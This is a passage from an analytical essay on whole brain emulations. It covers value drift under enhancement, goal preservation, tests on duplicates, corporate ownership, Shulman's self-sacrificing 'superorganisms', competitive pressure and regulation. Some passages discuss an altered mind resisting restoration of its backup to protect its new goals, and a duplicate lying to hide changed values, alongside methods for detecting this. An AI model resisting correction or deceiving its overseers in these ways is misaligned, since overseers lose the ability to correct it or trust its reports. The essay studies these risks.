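However, a large enough gain in ability can outweigh the drawback of a change in goals. Suppose a modification would double the bench-maker's output but leave it devoting only 60 percent of its effort to benches and the rest to poetry. It should accept, because it would still make 20 percent more benches than before. If the modification left only 40 percent for benches, it should refuse. Omohundro also recognised that some exceptional systems would want to change their own utility functions.

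Bostrom wrote that a tendency to revolt against one's goals could at most be a law of human psychology, and he doubted even that. But an upload has a human psychology, and people often want to change what they want. A smoker may wish to lose the craving for cigarettes, and a jealous husband may wish to be less jealous. These cases are consistent with the argument, because the smoker rejects the craving on the basis of other present desires, such as a wish to live longer.

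Growing up is harder to explain this way. Agar points out that most children love their toys but still look forward to adulthood, even though they can see that adults have other interests. People also choose to have children, take up a religion or move abroad, knowing that this may change their priorities in ways they can't foresee. They seem to trust the person they will become, at least within limits. An upload could trust its enhanced self in the same way, and would then accept changes that the bench-maker would refuse.

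Human values are also less tidy than a utility function. The same person may put ambition first at work and friendship first at a funeral. An upload that wanted to protect its values would have to decide what they are, and ranking them consistently would mean choosing between desires that had coexisted. If it favored ambition in every close case, it might neglect its friends far more than the original person ever had, and so change its values while trying to preserve them.

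The argument for goal preservation gives uploads a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that they will keep their present goals. It applies best to their deepest commitments. For example, few parents would take a pill that made them smarter but stopped them loving their children.

### How values could change by accident

An enhancement could change an upload's values without anyone intending it, because the brain does not separate goals from abilities as neatly as a computer program can. A programmer can write a chess program with its goal and its search method in different places, then improve the search without touching the goal. In the brain, dopamine affects movement, attention and learning, as well as how strongly people want things. Some patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that mimic dopamine to help them move begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. An upload that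 adjusted the same system to concentrate better might also acquire a new appetite or lose an old one.

Values can also change without any direct interference. A mind that spots patterns much faster may be bored by music it used to love, or by conversation with its friends. A cleverer mind may also notice that its beliefs don't support what it has been doing. Someone who gives up meat after learning more about animals has the same concern for suffering and has corrected a mistake. This can be hard to tell apart from value drift from the outside, because behavior changes in both cases.

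A performance test would miss most of this. Selection for ability, as in a search by trial and error, could even encourage it. Imagine two altered copies that take the same year-long test in engineering. One thinks slightly better than the original. The other thinks no better, but has stopped caring about its family and spends its evenings working. The second copy may well get the higher score, and the operator would then use it as the template for the next generation. (An employer might choose that copy deliberately, which is a different problem.)

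Online commenters on altered uploads disagree about how harmful a small drift in values would be. One thought that a change in how a mind weighs its goals could be fairly harmless, because a powerful mind may be able to satisfy most of them at once. Suppose an upload divides its resources in proportion to how much it cares about each goal, and spends half of them on other people. If an enhancement makes it ten times as rich but cuts other people's share to 40 percent, they still get eight times as much as before, but they get nothing if its concern for them disappears.

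Another participant found this far too optimistic. They thought the mind was more likely to lose its compassion but still want people around and still enjoy power or cruelty. Such a mind could do more harm than one with no interest in people. Nobody knows which kind of drift is more likely, but the pessimistic case is at least possible, because brain injuries can make people callous without much reducing their scores on intelligence tests.

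### Backups and duplicates

A backup made before the change would preserve the upload's values. Whether restoring it would save the person or only produce a replica depends on the theory of identity. Schneider argues that it would produce a replica, because an exact copy could exist while the original was still alive, and the copy would then plainly be a different person. Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply is that the person survives as both the original and the copy.

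The more practical problem is that an upload that has lost its compassion may not want to restore the backup. By Omohundro's argument, it would protect its new goals as firmly as it once protected the old ones. So before the change, the upload has to give someone else the authority to decide. Even then, restoring the backup wouldn't recover any money the altered version had spent, or recall the copies it had made.

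Testing the change on a duplicate avoids some of this, because the unaltered upload stays in charge and can watch what happens. It can also ask the duplicate whether the change was a good idea. But if the change altered the duplicate's standards as well as its abilities, the duplicate will judge by the altered standards.

How strongly a modified duplicate's approval suggests that its values are undamaged depends on how often a duplicate with damaged values would disapprove. If damaged duplicates approve as often as undamaged ones, approval is no evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a modification damages the upload's values, and that duplicates with undamaged values approve of the change 95 percent of the time and those with damaged values 80 percent of the time. Disapproval is much stronger evidence than approval in this example, because approval raises the chance that the values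 are undamaged only from 50 to 54 percent, while disapproval lowers it to 20 percent.

The duplicate may also lie. It remembers being the original, so it knows what the original hopes to hear, and if its goals have changed, it has a reason to deny it. A safer method is to compare how duplicates behave. The operator could give altered and unaltered copies the same thousand choices about money, friends and strangers, without revealing which were tests. Unaltered copies would sometimes disagree with each other, so the operator would look for disagreement above that level. This would detect many changes of value, although the operator would still have to work out which came from better reasoning.

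One way to tell is to have the duplicate explain itself to the unaltered upload. If it can persuade the upload with reasons the upload can check, the upload has learned something by its own standards. This works for the person who gave up meat, but it fails when the reasons are too difficult for the unaltered mind to follow, which is where enhancement would achieve the most.

Unlike the original, the duplicate remembers life both before and after the change, but an addict also remembers life before and after addiction. Agar thinks responsible parents should stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army because the future adult will be better informed and the child wants to become that adult. He says that people who don't expect to undergo radical enhancement have no such reason to accept an enhanced judge's verdict on their marriages or favourite novels. By the same reasoning,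 a duplicate's opinion should matter more to an upload that already hopes to become like it.

Small steps make each judgement easier, because a slightly altered mind can still explain itself to its predecessor. But approval, like the general's memory, may not carry over from one end of the chain to the other, so the first version might be appalled by the last even if every version approved of the next. An upload could guard against this by periodically waking the first version from its backup and asking its opinion. Long pauses between steps would also help, by giving each version time to notice a change in its values and look for ways to prevent the next one.

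An upload that gave its first version a veto might never mature. An eight-year-old with power over the adult's decisions would probably forbid many things the adult was right to do. The first version can reliably tell whether its values are still there, but it is much less reliable at judging whether the newer ones are better. An upload could let it veto changes to a short list of commitments, such as not harming people, and treat its views on everything else as advice.

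## Would employers, owners or rivals force the pace?

If a company or government controls the computer an upload runs on, the upload's worries about its identity and values may not count for much. The operator will care more about how much extra work an altered copy would do and what its competitors are offering.

### Who would run the first uploads

Hanson (2000) argued in *Corporate Uploads Take Over* that most of the first uploads would be corporate projects. He assumed that companies could run uploads for less than human wages at the time, while human labour was still valuable and well before most people could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Corporate uploads would then fill the available jobs first, and later uploads would have to compete with them.

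The argument depends on costs falling gradually. Hanson expected the first upload to cost less than $1 billion. Hardly anyone could pay that out of savings, but a company could spread the cost over billions of copies of one person. By the time millions of people could afford a scan, there might be little work left for them.

Robert Bradbury, another member of the mailing list, raised several objections. The hardware for an early upload would fill a room, and he thought it would take 10 to 15 years for the running cost to fall below what a person spends on food. He expected people with computer links to their brains to become stronger competitors in the meantime. He also thought investors might hesitate to fund a technology that would make their own education obsolete, and campaigners might persuade customers to insist on services from "real" people. Finally, he argued that most individuals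 would prefer gradual uploading, which might arrive before corporate uploads had any lead if investors put ten times as much money into it.

Hanson (2000) answered that almost any hardware that made humans more productive would do the same for uploads. He added that wages had risen for centuries while computers had become cheaper for decades, so he saw no reason for wages to fall first. He also didn't expect campaigners to achieve much if a human cost $50,000 a year and an upload cost $500.

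Bradbury was probably right about the early years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a central estimate of $40,000 an hour to run one upload, or about $350 million a year. If costs halved every two years, they would take about 26 years to fall to $50,000 a year and another 13 to reach $500. But high costs also support Hanson's conclusion about ownership, because only companies, governments and the very rich could run an upload.

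Bradbury also asked what use anyone would have for 15,000 copies of one accountant. A company with 3,000 copies of a scriptwriter might need 3,000 directors as well. Hanson replied that an upload only had to be as good as a well-paid human to earn the same pay. That is true of the first few copies, but thousands of them would soon push down pay in their speciality. The company would then have a reason to retrain its copies for other trades and to look for changes that helped them learn faster.

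### What an owner of many copies can afford

Suppose a scan costs $1 billion, each copy costs $500 a year to run, and the company rents copies out at $25,000 a year, half the human wage in Hanson's example. Each copy then earns $24,500 a year more than it costs to run, so about 41,000 copies would pay for the scan in one year, while a single copy would take about 41,000 years.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Suppose a modification costs $100 million to develop and makes every copy 5 percent more productive. If the company could get the same extra work by running more copies, the modification saves it 5 percent of $500, or $25 per copy per year. Recovering the cost would take four million years for a lone upload, four years for a company with a million copies, and about a day and a half for one with a billion.

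The company can also choose whom to scan. Hanson thought it would want someone smart and tough but "meek", who would live modestly and do the job without attracting attention. This person would accept being switched off, and would never think of revolt if the company treated them reasonably. Someone like that might be unusually willing to accept changes to their mind.

### Groups whose members accept deletion

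Shulman took this idea much further in his 2010 paper. He described "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. His argument runs as follows:

1. The group saves an upload at a moment when its loyalties are known. Examiners can give copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations and watch the emulation software as they respond.
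2. Every copy made from that saved state begins with the same motives. Each copy works for a short time and then makes way for a fresh one, before experience can change what it cares about.
3. Since nobody resists deletion, the group can try out training methods and modifications on huge numbers of copies, keep the best and reuse the hardware.
4. The group limits how many improved copies it makes, so their wages stay above their running costs. The profits pay for more experiments.
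5. Where most uploads earn little more than a subsistence wage, even a modest advantage in productivity lets the group outbid them for hardware.

To illustrate the last step, suppose an ordinary upload earns 1.02 for every 1 it spends on hardware, while a member of a group that is 5 percent more productive earns 1.07. If the group expands until the same hardware costs 1.05, its members still make a small profit, but ordinary uploads lose money and can no longer afford to run.

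Members of such a group would only have to accept that a better version will replace them, whether or not they want a better mind for themselves. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her life's projects. He also explains how loyalty could spread even if uploads start out selfish. If an upload cared equally about two copies it was about to make, but expected them not to care about each other, it would want to change them so that they did.

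The fourth step depends on trust. Shulman thinks patents and copyright would give improved minds poor protection, because companies spend much more on labour than they do on software today, so pirating minds would be more profitable than pirating software. Selfish copies would also be tempted to multiply until they had driven down their own wages. Copies that all wanted their group to succeed could limit their numbers without a court forcing them to.

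### Loyalty or contracts?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained upload would coordinate a bit better than strangers do, but doubts that this would lead to much larger groups. Teams and firms often share values, though nations do so far less, and even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. He also suspects that a mind's values would be hard to separate from the rest of it, so checking copies for disloyalty and correcting it might be expensive. Evolution and culture have already fitted people for loyal teams, and he thinks pushing them further could make them less mentally agile.

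Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. Farmers have always known that they might starve if their land produced too little. Similarly, an upload could agree, before being copied, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This requires people who will accept such a deal peacefully, but they don't have to be devoted to a group. Uploads would need property rights anyway to protect them from outsiders, and applying the same rules among copies would cost little more.

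This disagreement matters less for enhancement than it first appears, because Hanson also expects most uploads to be temporary copies. In both accounts, a copy that falls behind gives way to a better one, either out of loyalty or because it can't pay the rent.

Shulman and Hanson still disagree about scale. Shulman thinks superorganisms could dominate countries and perhaps form a world government, whereas Hanson expects organisations only somewhat larger than today's. Hanson's historical evidence seems a good reason to doubt that the largest groups would form, although no past organisation could test a loyal person and then staff itself with exact copies. Shulman has the better case on protecting improvements from theft. A court can't punish the theft of a mind until somebody discovers it, and by then the thief may have made thousands of copies.

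### When rivals adopt first

Competition can force firms to adopt an improvement that leaves them all worse off. Imagine ten equal firms that split a market worth 1,000 a year in proportion to the work their uploads do. A modification makes uploads 10 percent more productive and costs each firm that adopts it 3 a year.

| What the firms do | Income of a firm that adopts, after the cost | Income of a firm that refuses |
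|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | – | 100 |
| One firm adopts | 105.9 | 99.0 |
| Nine firms adopt | 97.9 | 91.7 |
| All ten adopt | 97 | – |

Each firm earns more by adopting, whatever the others do. Once all of them have adopted, each earns 97 instead of 100. If hardware costs every firm 95 a year, the last firm still refusing makes a loss and eventually closes.

Customers do gain from this, since they get 10 percent more work for the same money. The outcome is much worse if the modification harms the uploads, for example by removing their ability to daydream. Neither the customers nor the firms would bear that loss, so it would not slow adoption. Shulman warns that competition could also spread changes that raise productivity but carry a greater risk of insanity or altered values, because a cautious group might fall below subsistence before the danger became obvious.

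However, competition does more to spread improvements than to make firms fund new ones, because firms, like uploads, can free-ride on each other's research. The pressure to innovate would be strongest among a few large owners who could keep each discovery secret for a while and use it in millions of copies.

### What selection could remove

Competition could change what uploads are like even if no individual upload ever changed its mind. In 2006, Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes debated whether Hanson's upload society was desirable. Hughes closed by recommending Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) as a more careful treatment of the problem.

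Bostrom describes two ways competition could eliminate what people value. In one, minds hand over more and more of their knowledge, memories and personality to outside services, until each is little more than a module that makes decisions. In the other, which he calls "all work and no fun", agents that give up everything that makes life meaningful outcompete those that keep it. He likens the world that could result to a Disneyland without children, full of activity but with nobody in it whose existence we would value.

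A small disadvantage is enough to produce this if it lasts. Suppose a population of uploads is split into two equal groups, and one spends some of its capacity on music. For every 100 copies the other group makes in a round of copying, the musical group makes 99. After about 460 rounds, the musical group would make up only 1 percent of the population.

Bayesian Investor's *ems evolve* (2017) explains why people might go along with such losses. Most people would refuse a single step that visibly removed everything that mattered, such as consciousness. But giving up a millionth of what they care about for twice as much of everything else is a good trade, and so is the next one. After enough of these trades, it becomes hard to say how much of the person is left.

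Bostrom's scenarios need not come true, though. Bayesian Investor thinks people could design minds that enjoy their work without losing much of value, and that the capacity for fun would take up only a tiny part of a mind. But even a tiny disadvantage could add up over many generations. Employers may also have reasons to leave some pleasures alone, since a worker who never plays or rests may have fewer ideas, but this would protect only the pleasures that help the work at least as much as they hinder it.

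Bostrom considers banning the technologies responsible, but thinks bans would sacrifice too many benefits. He prefers a "singleton", a single top-level authority that can limit competition. It could be a world government, an artificial mind or even a moral code that everyone follows. Other, less ambitious restraints would have to work while some operators were still trying to get ahead.

### Consent and ownership

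Finney, a programmer who took part in the exchange of July 2000, thought uploads could be much less profitable for companies if they had the legal rights of humans. An upload that owned itself could keep its wages, leave its job and refuse to be altered. Companies would also have to get the law changed before they could make uploads by a method that killed the original person.

Hanson suggested that the first upload might come from a cryonics patient, someone frozen after death in the hope of later revival, because the law already treats such people as dead. Finney objected that they could not have given informed consent. Hanson replied that many could consent before being frozen, though not to the details of specific experiments.

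A right to refuse would protect an upload that wanted to stay as it was. It might do much less to slow enhancement in general, because an operator needs only a few people to agree. If one person in a million would accept radical alteration, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and a company could make a billion copies of one of them. Uploads that refused might still lose their jobs, and those that didn't own their hardware could have their rent raised. The right to refuse would therefore be much more useful to uploads that owned their hardware or had a guaranteed income.

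People might not grant uploads these rights at all. Hanson pointed out that shoppers buy goods made by foreign workers whose conditions would outrage them if the workers were neighbours, and that a company could keep its uploads away from ordinary human contact. A business worth trillions could also pay for a lot of lobbying. Finney expected workers who faced unemployment to vote for restrictions. Hanson thought this would depend on how much people relied on their wages, since those with varied investments would mostly gain from uploads.

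If every copy of an upload could vote, an owner could make enough loyal copies to form a majority and repeal any limit on enhancement. Hughes suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies, which would stop a large clan of copies from controlling both.

### Liability

Making operators pay for the harm their altered uploads cause would give them a reason to test for longer. Suppose a modification saves the operator of a million copies $25 million a year but has a 5 percent chance of a hidden defect that would eventually do $10,000 of damage per copy. The expected damage is $500 million, or 20 years of savings, so a fully liable operator would wait until further tests had shown the defect to be much less likely.

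But a company worth $1 billion can't pay $10 billion in damages, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. The modification would save that much in two years. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest of the damages if insurers knew how to judge the risk. Courts would also have to trace the damage to the modification, which may be hard when a mind's values change slowly. And if the law treats uploads as property, nobody can sue on behalf of a copy that the modification has made miserable.

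### Laws that one country could undermine

Hughes wanted laws against drugs or chips that make workers loyal, just as governments once outlawed serfdom and company towns. He also suggested reserving at least 30 percent of an upload's computing time for its own purposes. Hanson replied that enforcement would be a problem. In his example, running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can hire them legally for $1 million, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself, who won't complain, for $10,000. To catch him, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently.

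Hughes replied that people also break laws on tax and working conditions, and governments respond by improving enforcement. He thought technology could make monitoring cheaper, much as cameras and trackers can catch speeding drivers. Both men agreed that rules on upload wages would require some form of global governance, because otherwise companies could move to places without such rules.

Wage laws could also increase the pressure for enhancement. If an extra worker costs $1 a year, an employer gains five cents by making an existing worker 5 percent better. If the law raised that wage to $100, the same improvement would be worth $5. Limits on the number of copies would have a similar effect, and so would the tax on uploads and copies that Hanson preferred to a ban. This argument follows from ordinary price theory; neither Hanson nor Hughes discusses it. A government that wanted to protect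 uploads' wages without speeding up enhancement would have to regulate enhancement directly.

Enforcing direct rules would be harder still. Bayesian Investor points out that an authority would need to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough to spot deception. That would be difficult with a brain whose workings nobody can explain. An inspector with a registered copy of the original could at least look for changes in features that ordinary learning doesn't alter, such as the number of receptors of a particular type, but this wouldn't reveal enhancement by retraining or selection.

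International restrictions have a mixed record. Bayesian Investor's main example of success is the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Efforts to limit carbon emissions, nuclear proliferation and steroids in sport have had less conclusive results. Bayesian Investor thinks success requires wide agreement on the goal and on how to measure it, and enforcement that is cheap compared with the rewards of cheating. Enhancement looks more like steroids than CFCs, because the rewards go directly to the cheater and the evidence is inside a mind.

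The most common objection to restraint is that it would let someone else take the lead. Hanson asked how hard other nations would try to stop a country that had allowed uploads and made most of its citizens rich. Shulman thought a country without restrictions could soon gain overwhelming economic and military power. He added that a society of superorganisms might accept a war that killed 90 percent of its members, because it could replace them from saved copies.

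How much this matters depends on how fast economies grow. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the unrestricted one doubles every month while the restricted one doubles every two months. After a year, the unrestricted economy is 64 times as large as the other. If they grow by 3 percent and 2 percent a year instead, it takes about 71 years to become twice as large as the other, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate or change course. Anyone who shares Caplan's doubts about monthly doubling therefore has much less reason to worry about falling behind. Other countries could also retaliate, and Bradbury expected trade wars between nations that allowed uploads and nations that didn't.

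Hanson argued in 1994 that if politicians banned uploading, computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the first uploads to escape the ban would be cheaper to copy and have a larger advantage. Bayesian Investor thinks limits on scanning equipment or large server farms could postpone uploading somewhat, but expects that ordinary people will eventually be able to make the hardware themselves.

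### Monopolies and agreements between rivals

A monopolist would have no competitors pushing it to enhance its uploads quickly. It could test each change for years, or decide that its uploads were good enough. But it would also own every copy, so it could spread the cost of an improvement over more copies than a firm with competitors could, and no upload could leave for a more careful employer. Having a monopoly would not give the owner any reason to protect the uploads. The monopoly might not last long either, since Hanson doubted that a leading project could keep its secrets for much more than a year.

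A government with a monopoly could keep other people from experimenting. Shulman suggests it could staff its police with short-lived copies of one trusted upload, perhaps one copy for every resident. At Hanson's price of $500 a year per copy, this would cost a country of 100 million people $50 billion a year. Shulman acknowledges that the same force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent.

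Rivals might instead agree to hold back. In the example with ten firms, an agreement not to adopt would leave each with 100 instead of 97. Each could still earn 105.9 by cheating, so the agreement would need inspections. Competition authorities might also object, because customers would lose the extra work.

Shulman proposes joint inspection teams in which every party includes copies of its own trusted uploads. Open-source software would protect them from tampering, and every member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, and the team would regularly be reset to a saved state, so its members couldn't carry secrets home. This might solve an old problem in arms control, where countries refuse inspections because they fear spies. The proposal assumes each side can tell whether its own inspectors are loyal, which Hanson doubts.

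An agreement can work without catching every cheater. Bayesian Investor notes that most laws aim only to keep crime tolerable, and suggests that the authorities could wait to suppress forbidden uploads until they made up about 1 percent of the population. Waiting would work for small improvements, because an altered group that makes 1 percent more copies than the others in each round would need about 460 rounds to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. If a round lasted a day, that would take 15 months, or more than 1,200 subjective years for uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans.

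It would not work for a large improvement, because a group that could make 100 copies for every one that others made would grow from 1 percent of the total to half in a single round, before anyone had time to respond.
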